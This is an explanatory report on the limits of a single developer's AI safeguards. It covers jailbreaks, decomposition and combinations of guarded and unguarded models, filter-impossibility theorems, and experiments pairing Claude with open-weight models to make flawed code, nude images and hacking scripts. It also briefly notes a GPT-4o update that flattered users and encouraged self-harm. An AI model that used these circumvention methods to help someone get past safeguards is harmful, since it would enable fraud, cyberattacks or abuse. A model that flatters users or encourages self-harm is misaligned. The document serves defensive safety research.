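# Unguarded substitutes and combinations of models as limits on one developer's AI safeguards

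## Why one company's safeguards may not cover the whole problem

Companies that develop large AI models use safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop people from using the models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, sexual images of real people and other harm. A company's safeguards cover only its own models, and companies differ a good deal in how strict they are. Some models are released in a form that lets users remove the safeguards entirely. Someone refused by one model can therefore turn to another, or use two models for different parts of the same job. People disagree about how much a single developer's safeguards achieve under these conditions. The answer affects what a company should block and how much it can fairly inconvenience honest users.

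### Safeguards on hosted and downloadable models

Most of the strongest models run on computers their developer controls. People use them through a website, an app or a programming interface without getting a copy of the model, so the developer can limit misuse in several ways. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, first by rewarding the kinds of answers people rate highly, then by attacking the model with hostile prompts and training it to resist them. It can add filters, usually small separate AI systems called classifiers, to block requests and answers that look dangerous. It can also monitor users over days or weeks and ban those who misuse the model.

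In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available, with several safeguards in place. Its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Flagged requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err towards blocking, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company also keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Judging a user's requests together over time, instead of one by one, is called stateful monitoring. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company bans users by revoking their access, and how it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from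 opening new ones.

No single safeguard is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the usual remedy, which is to layer imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. A guarded model is one whose developer controls access to it and layers safeguards in this way.

Nearly all of a developer's safeguards depend on it keeping control of the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), publication gives more people access to the model and lets them customise it and run it on their own machines, while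 the developer can neither withdraw it nor, by default, see what anyone does with it.

A user who runs a downloaded model can leave out its filters, because they are separate from the model. The user can also undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a modest amount of new data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Monitoring and bans require a central service that requests pass through, which a downloaded model doesn't have. A company that hosts open-weight models for others may be able to do some monitoring, but users can avoid it by running the model privately.

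A developer also cannot undo a mistake in an open-weight model after releasing it. In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that year. Users were downloading that model over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

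Removing dangerous material from the training data is the safeguard most likely to survive later users' attempts to unlock dangerous knowledge, because the model has less of it to unlock. Casper and colleagues cite work in which this filtering markedly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and one attempt, on gpt-oss, in which it was ineffective. Filtering is less suited to cybersecurity, because attacking and defending a system take largely the same knowledge.

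An unguarded model is one that complies with harmful requests, either because its developer released it that way or because somebody removed its safeguards. An open-weight model is not necessarily unguarded, although making it so takes little work. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are intrinsically safer, since the safeguards of closed models fail too.

### Breaking a guarded model and going around it

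The best-known way to defeat safeguards is a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets the guarded model itself to produce what its developer meant to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock behaviour that was probably harmless, from narrow ones, which unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

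Jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least on the best-defended models. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. Seven months later, Anthropic reported that outsiders seeking rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive. As it succeeds, attackers have more reason to look for methods that don't require a jailbreak.

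The simplest such route is substitution, in which the attacker does the whole task with another model or tool instead of the guarded model. The guarded model's developer sees at most a refused request, and improving its own safeguards cannot affect what the attacker does with the substitute. The attacker is limited by the substitute's quality, because it has to be good enough at every part of the task.

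An attacker who combines models doesn't need an unguarded model that can do the whole task, because the guarded model can still do some of the work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many malicious tasks contain parts that are hard but harmless and parts that are malicious but easy. The attacker gives the hard parts to the strong, guarded model and the malicious parts to a weak model that will comply. In one of their examples, the goal was a realistic nude image. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 refused to make one, and an older open-weight generator complied but produced unrealistic pictures. Using both models produced a realistic image, because DALL-E 3 made an innocent beach scene and the older generator altered it.

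The attack involved no jailbreak. Refusal training and filters act on a request or its answer, and in this case both were harmless. The harm came later, when the attacker used the answer with another model that the first developer did not control. Jones and colleagues therefore conclude that even a perfectly aligned model, one that never produces a malicious output, can enable misuse. Training the model to refuse more reliably does not help, because it received no request that it should have refused. Its developer could block the harmless request too, but that would turn away everyone who sends the same request for ordinary reasons.

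Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller requests that may each look harmless, and an attacker can do it with a single model. Bengio and colleagues count it as a form of jailbreaking, while Jones and colleagues reserve that word for methods that circumvent a model's refusal mechanism. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a developer can often fix a jailbreak by training against it, but has no comparable fix when the model behaved as intended. Unlike substitution, composition leaves the guarded model's developer with a record of the hard, harmless half of the work, and stateful monitoring might find a pattern in it.

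### Marginal risk and uplift

Whether a safeguard matters depends on what an attacker could have done without the model it protects. Writing about open-weight releases, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave this question its standard framing as marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, traces the phrase to an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, which proposed comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology.

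Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps. An analyst specifies the threat and who poses it, the risk that exists without open models, the defences that exist without them, the evidence of what open models add, how easily society could defend against the addition, and the assumptions and uncertainties in the analysis. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, from February 2024, they judged that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without consent, because users could tailor a model to a particular person and needed little skill. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so such judgements need updating as models change.

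Uplift, a narrower idea than marginal risk, is how much a model raises an attacker's success above what the attacker could achieve without it. When Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's underlying model could give malicious actors uplift, it meant help towards serious harm that they could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group of people the model and another group only the alternative, then comparing how well they do. Marginal risk also depends on how many attackers there are, how much damage they would do and what defences they face.

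Both quantities are differences, so they depend on the baseline. Suppose that novices succeed at some task 5% of the time with a search engine, 25% with an open-weight model and 30% with a guarded model whose safeguards have failed. The guarded model's uplift is 25 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over the open-weight model. The choice of baseline can therefore determine the conclusion before anyone has collected evidence. It can also hide a trend, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, small increases in marginal risk that are each acceptable alone can add up to a large increase in total risk over successive releases.

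### Two views of what safeguards are for

One view is that unguarded substitutes make a single developer's safeguards pointless. If an attacker can use another model instead, a refusal delays them by a few minutes, while security researchers and biologists lose a good tool.

An episode in June 2026 gave this view some support. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. When Anthropic then tested other models on the same material, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion,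 offered this as proof that the bypass was minor. But the result also counts against the safeguard, because it is hard to see whom the block on Fable 5 protects if all those models can do the task. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. The company says it blocks some tasks that are probably harmless to keep a margin around the dangerous ones.

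On the rival view, the point holds for easy tasks but not for hard ones. A serious attack usually takes several steps, and the hard step is the one that the attacker's available substitutes are least able to do. A developer can therefore stop worrying about what weaker models already do and concentrate on the steps that need its own. Anthropic comes close to this view in its user guidance for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, which describes the cybersecurity safeguards as a block on "Mythos-level capabilities", meaning those of the less restricted version it gives to selected defenders. The company's proposed scale for jailbreaks likewise gives a low score for capability gain where weaker models could do as much. Anthropic has also acted on this view at some sacrifice. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company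 stopped general release of new frontier models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The hard-step view depends on two conditions. First, the guarded model must stay ahead of the best substitute for long enough to make the gap worth defending. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at less than a year. Second, the developer must be able to recognise the hard step when somebody asks for it. Combining models threatens this second condition in particular because, as Jones and colleagues showed, the difficult steps of a malicious task can be separate from the malicious ones. This is a problem for the usual release strategy, which looks safe because only the strongest models can carry out complex malicious tasks, and those models refuse.

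The first view also has a weakness, because it assumes that attackers will switch. Some may instead give up, settle for something worse, or keep using the guarded model until its developer catches them. Abuse that moves from a defended place to a less defended one is called displacement, and how much of it occurs depends on the attackers as well as the models.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Theory can establish whether a safeguard that checks answers one at a time could ever stop a patient attacker. Experiments with pairs of models test how much an attacker gains by combining them, and measurements of open-weight models show how well they can substitute for guarded ones. It is harder to learn what attackers do in practice. Developers report some of the misuse they detect, but these reports omit attackers who escaped notice, and larger samples of which models attackers choose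 only partly correct for this. The history of email spam shows what abusers did when defended networks shut them out. Developers' written rules set out how a company may respond when a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

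## Why harmless answers can add up to harm, and why the hardest step matters

Most filters check one request or answer at a time, but an attacker can spread a task over many requests. Theory can show what such filters cannot guarantee. How much an attacker gains is a separate question that depends on which parts of the task are difficult and what else the attacker could use for them.

### Checking answers one at a time

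In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) treat a filter as a rule that sorts all possible texts into permitted and forbidden ones and replaces forbidden texts with something harmless, such as a refusal. They focus on rules about meaning, such as a ban on explaining how to commit tax fraud, because a text can explain the crime without using any banned word.

Their main theorem, about disguised answers, assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code a user describes, and that whoever runs the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. An encoded explanation of tax fraud is as harmful as a plain one to someone who can decode it, so a consistent filter has to forbid both. Since any innocent-looking text might be a forbidden text in some code, the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

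That assumption is strong. The researchers accepted that the models of 2023 made too many mistakes to satisfy it, though they expected tools such as code interpreters to help. The theorem also rules out only certainty, so a filter could still catch 99% of forbidden answers, and most developers would be glad to have one that did. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a related result by another route. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts faces serious computational barriers, and that in some natural settings no efficient filter can tell whether an answer is harmful. These too are limits on what a filter can guarantee in the worst case.

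Assembling harm from permitted pieces requires much less of the model. Glukhov and colleagues describe mosaic prompting, a kind of decomposition in which the user requests each harmless piece in a separate conversation. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, but consists largely of ordinary functions. They write the forbidden result as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. The filter correctly passes each piece, and a more accurate filter would too, because neither the structure nor the other pieces appear in that conversation.

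In its most extreme form, the argument applies to any filter that lets through at least two different answers. Two distinguishable answers can carry one bit of information, and enough bits can encode any text, provided the model follows the necessary instructions. The only defense the researchers found was to restrict users to a list of approved requests and answers. A developer could in principle check every combination on the list, but this could require unreasonable resources, and the model would be little more than a lookup table.

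Under the same formula, the attacker has to supply the knowledge of how to join the pieces. The pieces help only if they are harder to get than that knowledge. A model may print any letter, for example, but a person who can put the letters in the right order to form a text already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this and recommend judging the practical risk case by case. Their theorem about disguised answers does not apply to systems that consider all of a user's requests and answers together, although they expect mosaic prompting to remain a problem for such systems.

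### What leaks, and what stopping it would cost

Two years later, in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, some of the same researchers (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaced the question of whether an answer is permitted with a measure of how much an attacker learns from it. In one example, someone who wants to defraud old people asks about common frauds, as a worried relative might, and about earning a person's trust, as a new carer might. No answer breaks a rule, but the attacker ends up knowing more. The researchers call this person an inferential adversary, whose success depends on what they can work out from the answers, whereas someone using a jailbreak succeeds only when the model produces a particular forbidden output.

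Suppose the attacker has a forbidden question with one correct answer. Let p₀ be the attacker's confidence in that answer before talking to the model and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm reflects how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying by p₁ gives less weight to gains that leave the attacker unsure. Going from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% both multiply confidence by nine, but with natural logarithms the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

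A developer might cap the expected leakage from any single exchange at a small amount ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k exchanges then leak at most kε plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. That term is zero in simple cases, such as when the answers are independent given what the attacker already believed, and the bound then grows in proportion to the number of questions. To keep the total for 100 questions to at most 1, the developer has to cap each at 0.01. When the answers depend on one another, they can leak more together than separately, as the two halves of a lock combination do.

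The cap also limits what honest users can learn. The researchers prove that an honest user's gain from an exchange is at most ε, plus whatever the user wants to know that is separate from the attacker's knowledge, plus any information that would push an attacker towards a harmless conclusion. Somebody planning a holiday loses almost nothing, because almost everything they want to know is separate. A vaccine researcher whose questions overlap heavily with a weapon-maker's may be left with little more than ε. The proof treats usefulness as information gained, and it assumes a list of forbidden questions and some account of what attackers already believe. No developer has a complete version of either, so the result is more useful for identifying which users would lose information than for deciding what to block.

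The cost looks simpler when counted in requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, suppose that for every request an attacker needs, other users send harmless requests for the same thing. A developer who cannot tell them apart has to treat them alike. Blocking one necessary request is enough to stop a task, so the cheapest policy is to find, for each task, the necessary request that the fewest honest users share. Let D be the number of honest requests the developer would have to refuse to stop every task this way, and B the number it is willing to refuse on average. The lowest attack success rate it can then reach is

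1 − B/D,

or zero once B reaches D. Stopping half the attacks costs half of D. In one test set, 91 tasks needed 365 different requests, each with one harmless counterpart, and stopping every attack meant refusing 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or about 25%. The formula assumes that the attacker tries once and that account histories don't help the developer. When honest users ask from long-standing, recognisable accounts and attackers from new ones, the developer can do far better.

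Leakage also depends on how good the model is. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, compare a real model with an ideal one that reproduces the patterns of its training data perfectly. Let R be the probability that the real model's answers to k allowed questions, once combined, yield something forbidden, and let R₀ be the same probability for the ideal model. They prove that

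|R − R₀| ≤ √(kΔ/2),

where Δ is the model's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers to allowed questions still fall short of the ideal. Larger models usually have a lower Δ, which forces R closer to R₀. If the ingredients of a harmful result lie scattered through the training data, R₀ may be high, and a better model can then assemble more from them. Liao and colleagues are careful to add that risk need not rise with size, and that the theorem creates no danger where the ingredients are missing.

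The bound is also very loose for answers of realistic length. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with five questions the bound is informative only when Δ is below 0.4. But Δ accumulates over a whole answer, so a shortfall of 0.01 per token (a word fragment that the model predicts) adds up to 3 over 300 tokens. The theorem describes a plausible mechanism, but its strength has to be measured in experiments.

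### Whether safety is a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion without mathematics in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email, written to trick someone into opening a malicious link or file, may read exactly like a normal work email. The malicious part is in the link or file, which the model never receives. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails at all. The same difficulty arises in biology, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. People running a disinformation campaign can likewise use a model to write accurate news summaries and add the misleading context themselves.

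In all these cases the model lacks the information it would need to tell good uses from bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners. They also think a developer can identify malicious accounts afterwards much more easily than it can build safety into the model, because investigators can take their time and may have hundreds of requests from one account to examine.

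They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They still defended developers who block all nude images, arguing that this is a reasonable tradeoff, while refusing to write any emails is not.

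This correction weakens the general claim more than the exceptions do. Under it, a refusal can be worthwhile even when the model can't tell good uses from bad ones, if honest users lose little by it. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) made a similar point in reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that aligning models was not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

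The biology example also rests on a claim about which steps are hard. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about creating pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. If they were right, refusing to give the information achieved little. But if a model became good at one of the hard parts, refusing to help with it could achieve a good deal, and their general argument doesn't rule that out.

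### An attacker with several models

Jones and colleagues put the problem of combined models in a form that makes the attacker's options explicit. Let M be the set of models the attacker can use. In each round the attacker chooses a model m from M and a prompt x, and receives an output o = m(x). The transcript τ is the record of all earlier models, prompts and outputs. A success test r gives r(o) = 1 if the output is the malicious thing the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The attacker is then a function

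a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ),

which takes the available models, the transcript and the success test and returns the next prompt and the model to send it to. The attacker wins when r(oₙ) = 1 and loses after N rounds without a success.

Any model in M may produce the winning output, and it can build on harmless outputs already in the transcript. If M contains only one model, the definition reduces to ordinary misuse of that model. M grows whenever any company releases a new model, so a developer's safety tests can go out of date even if its own model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing combinations after release.

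The definition makes sense only if the attacker's own ability is limited. Otherwise, someone who could already write a malicious program would count as misusing a model just by asking it to copy the program out. Jones and colleagues suggest two realistic situations in which this limit holds: automated attacks, where a human has to fix the strategy in advance, and tasks beyond any human, where the attacker needs a model that exceeds human ability. They mostly studied automation. Any other model the attacker uses must also be limited, so Sun and colleagues count only tasks that the attacker's own model cannot complete without the guarded service.

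Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give a formula for uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here T is a set of malicious tasks, and each r is now the share of those tasks completed rather than the success test above. The first r is the share the attacker completes with help from the strong, guarded model. The second is the share the weak, unguarded model completes when the attacker simply asks it.

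To measure uplift properly, Brown and colleagues needed tasks that the weak model fails, the guarded model refuses when asked directly, and a strong model without safeguards could do. Most existing tests were unsuitable because an internet search or an open-weight model was enough to pass them. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 in biology and some more in cybersecurity. Uplift on these questions is likely to be much higher than across everything attackers attempt, because the set excludes every task the weak model could do.

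### A four-step example

An invented example shows how the choice of step affects uplift. Suppose a harmful task has four steps, all of which must succeed, and success at each step is independent of the others. The attacker has an unguarded model and some access to a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Their chances of success at each step are as follows.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
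|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Frontier model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Multiplying across a row gives the chance of completing the task. That chance is about 0.03 for the unguarded model alone and 0.51 for the frontier model with no restrictions, an uplift of 0.48. If the frontier model refuses only the fourth step, the attacker uses it for the first three and the unguarded model for the last, and succeeds with probability 0.04, so this single refusal removes nearly all the uplift. If the frontier model refuses only the first three steps, the attacker uses the unguarded model for those and the frontier model for the fourth, and succeeds with probability 0.39, so most of the uplift remains.

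Now suppose that somebody releases a better unguarded model, which manages the fourth step half the time.

| Steps the frontier model will do | Success when the unguarded model's fourth step is 0.05 | Success when it is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| All four | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First three only | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Fourth only | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The attacker now succeeds about a third of the time with no help from the frontier model. Refusing the fourth step lowers success only from 0.51 to 0.43, so the safeguard has lost most of its effect even though the frontier model's developer changed nothing. Refusing that step is now slightly less effective than refusing the other three, although refusing those three would inconvenience more people if each step attracts a similar number of honest requests.

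When the frontier model refuses a step, the attacker's chance of success is multiplied by the ratio of the unguarded model's success rate on that step to the frontier model's. For the fourth step this ratio was 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, and it rose to five sixths. A step's difficulty alone is a poor guide to how much refusing it helps. If both models succeeded at a step only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 1, and refusing that step would not lower the attacker's chance of success.

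Some tasks may have no step at which the frontier model is much better than the unguarded one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, used an automated system to split harmful tasks into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six. If the unguarded model has a 0.90 chance of success on each of nine steps and the frontier model has a 0.95 chance, their overall chances are 0.39 and 0.63. That is a substantial uplift, but refusing any one step only lowers the attacker's chance from 0.63 to 0.60, because the attacker can use the unguarded model for that step. Guarding only the hardest step therefore does little when the frontier model is slightly better at every step.

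### When guarding the hard step works

The example shows why substitutes must be poor at the guarded step. It assumes the other condition, that the developer can recognise the step.

How poor the substitutes are depends partly on the attacker. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and the point at which harm becomes feasible to a gate at some height. Experts, criminal groups and states start with different rungs, or resources, already in place, and a model may add a few more. The same model can therefore make a large difference to one attacker and almost none to another. Musheno recommends aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI is weakening. In the example, the 0.05 should describe the best the attacker could do with any substitute, including a hired expert or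 an older tool.

Finding the barrier takes evidence about real attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for bottlenecks in the stages of a cyberattack, using incident records from the security firm Mandiant and experts' estimates of what each stage cost in past cases. The bottleneck may also be a step that a model does not perform, as payment processing was for spammers. The same may be true in biology. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage practical work. Help with writing evidently did not remove the difficulty of the bench work, at least with those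 models.

The step is harder to recognise when it looks harmless. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open-weight model that flags unsafe text, on single prompts from attacks that split up a harmful question. They paired each prompt with one from a split-up question that leading models answer freely. The model ranked the prompt from the harmful question as more suspicious about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on examples of the attack raised this to 76%. On jailbreak prompts, the model scored 71% before such training and 89% after. The harmless questions came from neighbouring topics, so the test was harder than picking the same prompts out of everyday traffic.

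Considering all of a user's prompts together raised the score of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 71% on single prompts to 86%. The method depended on the developer knowing which prompts came from the same person, and false alarms became more common as harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's activity.

If the developer cannot link accounts, better analysis cannot fully solve the problem. Sun and colleagues imagine three accounts that each ask for a different piece of a task. The accounts could belong to a single attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers who never meet. The developer's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on them must treat both the same way. The developer could refuse the step to everyone, as some do with nude images, but would then have to accept that honest users lose that help too.

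Recognizing only some attackers' requests still gives some protection. In the original example, a developer that catches half of all attackers' requests for the fourth step reduces their chance of success from 0.51 to about 0.28, if each attacker asks only once.

### Dependent steps and repeated attempts

The example assumed that the steps are independent, which is probably not exactly true. A model that understands a task well enough for one step will probably do better at the next. But however the steps are correlated, refusing the fourth step is better than refusing the first three. A sequence of steps cannot succeed more often than its least likely step, so if the frontier model refuses the fourth, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.05. If it refuses the first three instead, the chances of failure at the four steps are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The chance that at least one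 step fails is no more than their sum, 0.80, so the attacker has at least a 0.20 chance of success.

Help that carries over between steps is more damaging. The calculation assumed that the unguarded model's chance at the fourth step stays at 0.05 no matter which model did the earlier work. Jones and colleagues designed some of their attacks to break that assumption by giving the weak model the strong model's solutions to related harmless tasks. If good work on the first three steps raised the unguarded model's chance at the fourth to 0.20, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.17 despite the refusal, about four times as often as before. A developer that tests substitutes only on their own will miss this increase.

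Repeated attempts can also undermine the policy. If each attempt at a step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in R attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. Eighteen attempts raise the unguarded model's chance at the fourth step from 0.05 to 0.60, the same as the frontier model's chance in one attempt. The attacker must be able to tell a success from a failure, as the success test in Jones and colleagues' definition assumes, and to tolerate the failures. Both conditions often hold for code that a computer can test in seconds. They hold less often for an experiment that takes weeks, or for an attack on a live network where a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

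For repetition to help, the failures must also be random. A success rate of 0.05 could mean that the model has a one-in-twenty chance on every attempt, or that it can do one in twenty tasks of this kind and always fails at the rest, in which case repeated attempts achieve nothing. A developer that wants to know how weak a substitute is should therefore test it many times on each task.

An attacker can also repeat requests to the guarded model. Sun and colleagues apply the same formula, with p as the chance that a request gets past the safeguard. If that chance is 0.10 and nothing limits the number of requests, 20 attempts give the attacker a 0.88 chance of getting at least one through. As attempts increase, the chance approaches 1 unless the developer blocks some necessary request every time, which also means blocking every honest request that looks the same. They assume that attackers can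 open new accounts that the developer cannot connect to the old ones, so their proposed remedies include reliable ways of linking accounts to people and a real cost for opening new accounts.

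## Experiments that combine a guarded model with an unguarded one

How much an attacker gains by combining a guarded model with an unguarded one depends on success rates that only experiments can measure. Since 2024, researchers have measured these rates by giving harmful tasks to each model alone and then to the pair. Pairs often do much better than either model alone, but the size of the gain depends on which unguarded model the attacker uses and what the researchers compare the pair against.

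### The first demonstration

Jones and colleagues published the first experiments of this kind in June 2024 and presented them in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their main conclusion, that testing models one at a time is inadequate, stayed the same. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they used, so their success rates are a poor guide to what attackers can do now. The experiments still matter for how they separated the effect of combining models from other explanations.

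The experiments covered four kinds of task: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, making realistic nude images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets to turn particular people against a politician. For the coding tasks, Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of three Claude 3 models in the study, wrote 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 tasks. In the combined attack, a guarded Claude model wrote secure code and an open-weight model then added the flaw.

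The researchers compared this with two baselines. In one, a single model tried the whole task in one request. In the other, a single model did both steps, first writing the sound code and then adding the flaw. Without the second baseline, a gain might have come from splitting the task, which needs only one model. The June 2024 version gives these success rates for the open-weight models, in per cent (the number before B is a model's size in billions of weights):

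| Open-weight model | Alone, one request | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Sonnet | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 3 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 17 | 42 | 40 | 50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | 16 | 24 | 30 | 31 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% on both baselines because it refused. Llama 2 70B nearly always complied but could rarely write working code. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, though neither exceeded about 3% alone.

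Other pairs gained much less. Mistral 7B already succeeded 24% of the time without help, so Claude 3 Opus only about doubled its success rate. Mixtral gained only six points from Opus and nothing from Haiku, the weakest Claude model. Llama 2 13B did its own half of the work so badly that it reached only 4% even with good code from Opus. An attacker gains most from a pair when the unguarded model can do the malicious step but not the difficult one.

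Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow as both kinds of model improved. Four of the five open-weight models did best with Opus, which fits that prediction. But replacing Haiku with Opus never raised the success rate by more than eight percentage points, and each figure had a sampling error of up to three points. With Opus, the success rate ranged from 4% to 50% depending on the open-weight model. The choice of unguarded model therefore mattered more in this test than the choice of guarded one. The unguarded model's size did not reliably predict success, since Mistral 7B beat the larger Mixtral.

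The image experiment gave a similar result. The researchers used 100 descriptions each of everyday activities, unrealistic settings and unusual poses. The pair described earlier, DALL-E 3 and an older open-weight generator, succeeded on 14% of the everyday activities, 30% of the unrealistic settings and 54% of the unusual poses, compared with at best 4%, 2% and 12% for either model alone. This time the researchers labelled the results themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each image.

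For the 130 hacking tasks, the weaker model came up with related harmless problems, the stronger model solved them, and the weaker model then used the solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% alone to 22% with Opus. Claude 3 Haiku, which answered some of these requests despite its safeguards, went from 4% to 11% in the second baseline, where it solved the related problems itself. Adding Opus raised that only to 13%, so most of Haiku's improvement did not depend on a second model.

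The manipulation experiment is the least informative about real harm, because its targets were accounts from a Russian disinformation operation and GPT-4 predicted their reactions from their old tweets. Combining Claude 3 Opus with Mistral 7B improved on the better single model by 5% when the manipulative tweets had one target and by 33% when they had two targets at once.

GPT-4 also judged all the code, deciding whether each program would run and do what the attacker wanted. Jones and colleagues used it because they had about 12,000 outputs to mark and thought experts would cost too much. Some of the researchers struggled to mark the code without a model's help. GPT-4 may well have passed programs that would have failed in use. Marking errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but they could easily explain the difference between 39% and 43%.

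### Questions that one model refuses and the other cannot answer

A year later, Brown and colleagues pointed out another weakness in these tasks. Newer guarded models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did not refuse the examples that Jones and colleagues had published, so an attacker could ask those models directly. Measuring uplift requires tasks that the guarded model refuses and the weak model fails.

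Existing question collections met at most one of the conditions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. HarmBench contains openly harmful requests, but after a simple jailbreak most models scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime parts.

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, then filtered the 4,800 results in three stages. They first kept the 4,042 questions on which three strong models that were willing to answer agreed, and treated the shared answer as correct. They then kept the 1,227 that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused. Finally, they kept only those that weaker open-weight models got wrong in at least four out of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. An appendix lists batches that add up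 to 7,500 candidates, so the figure of 4,800 is uncertain. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

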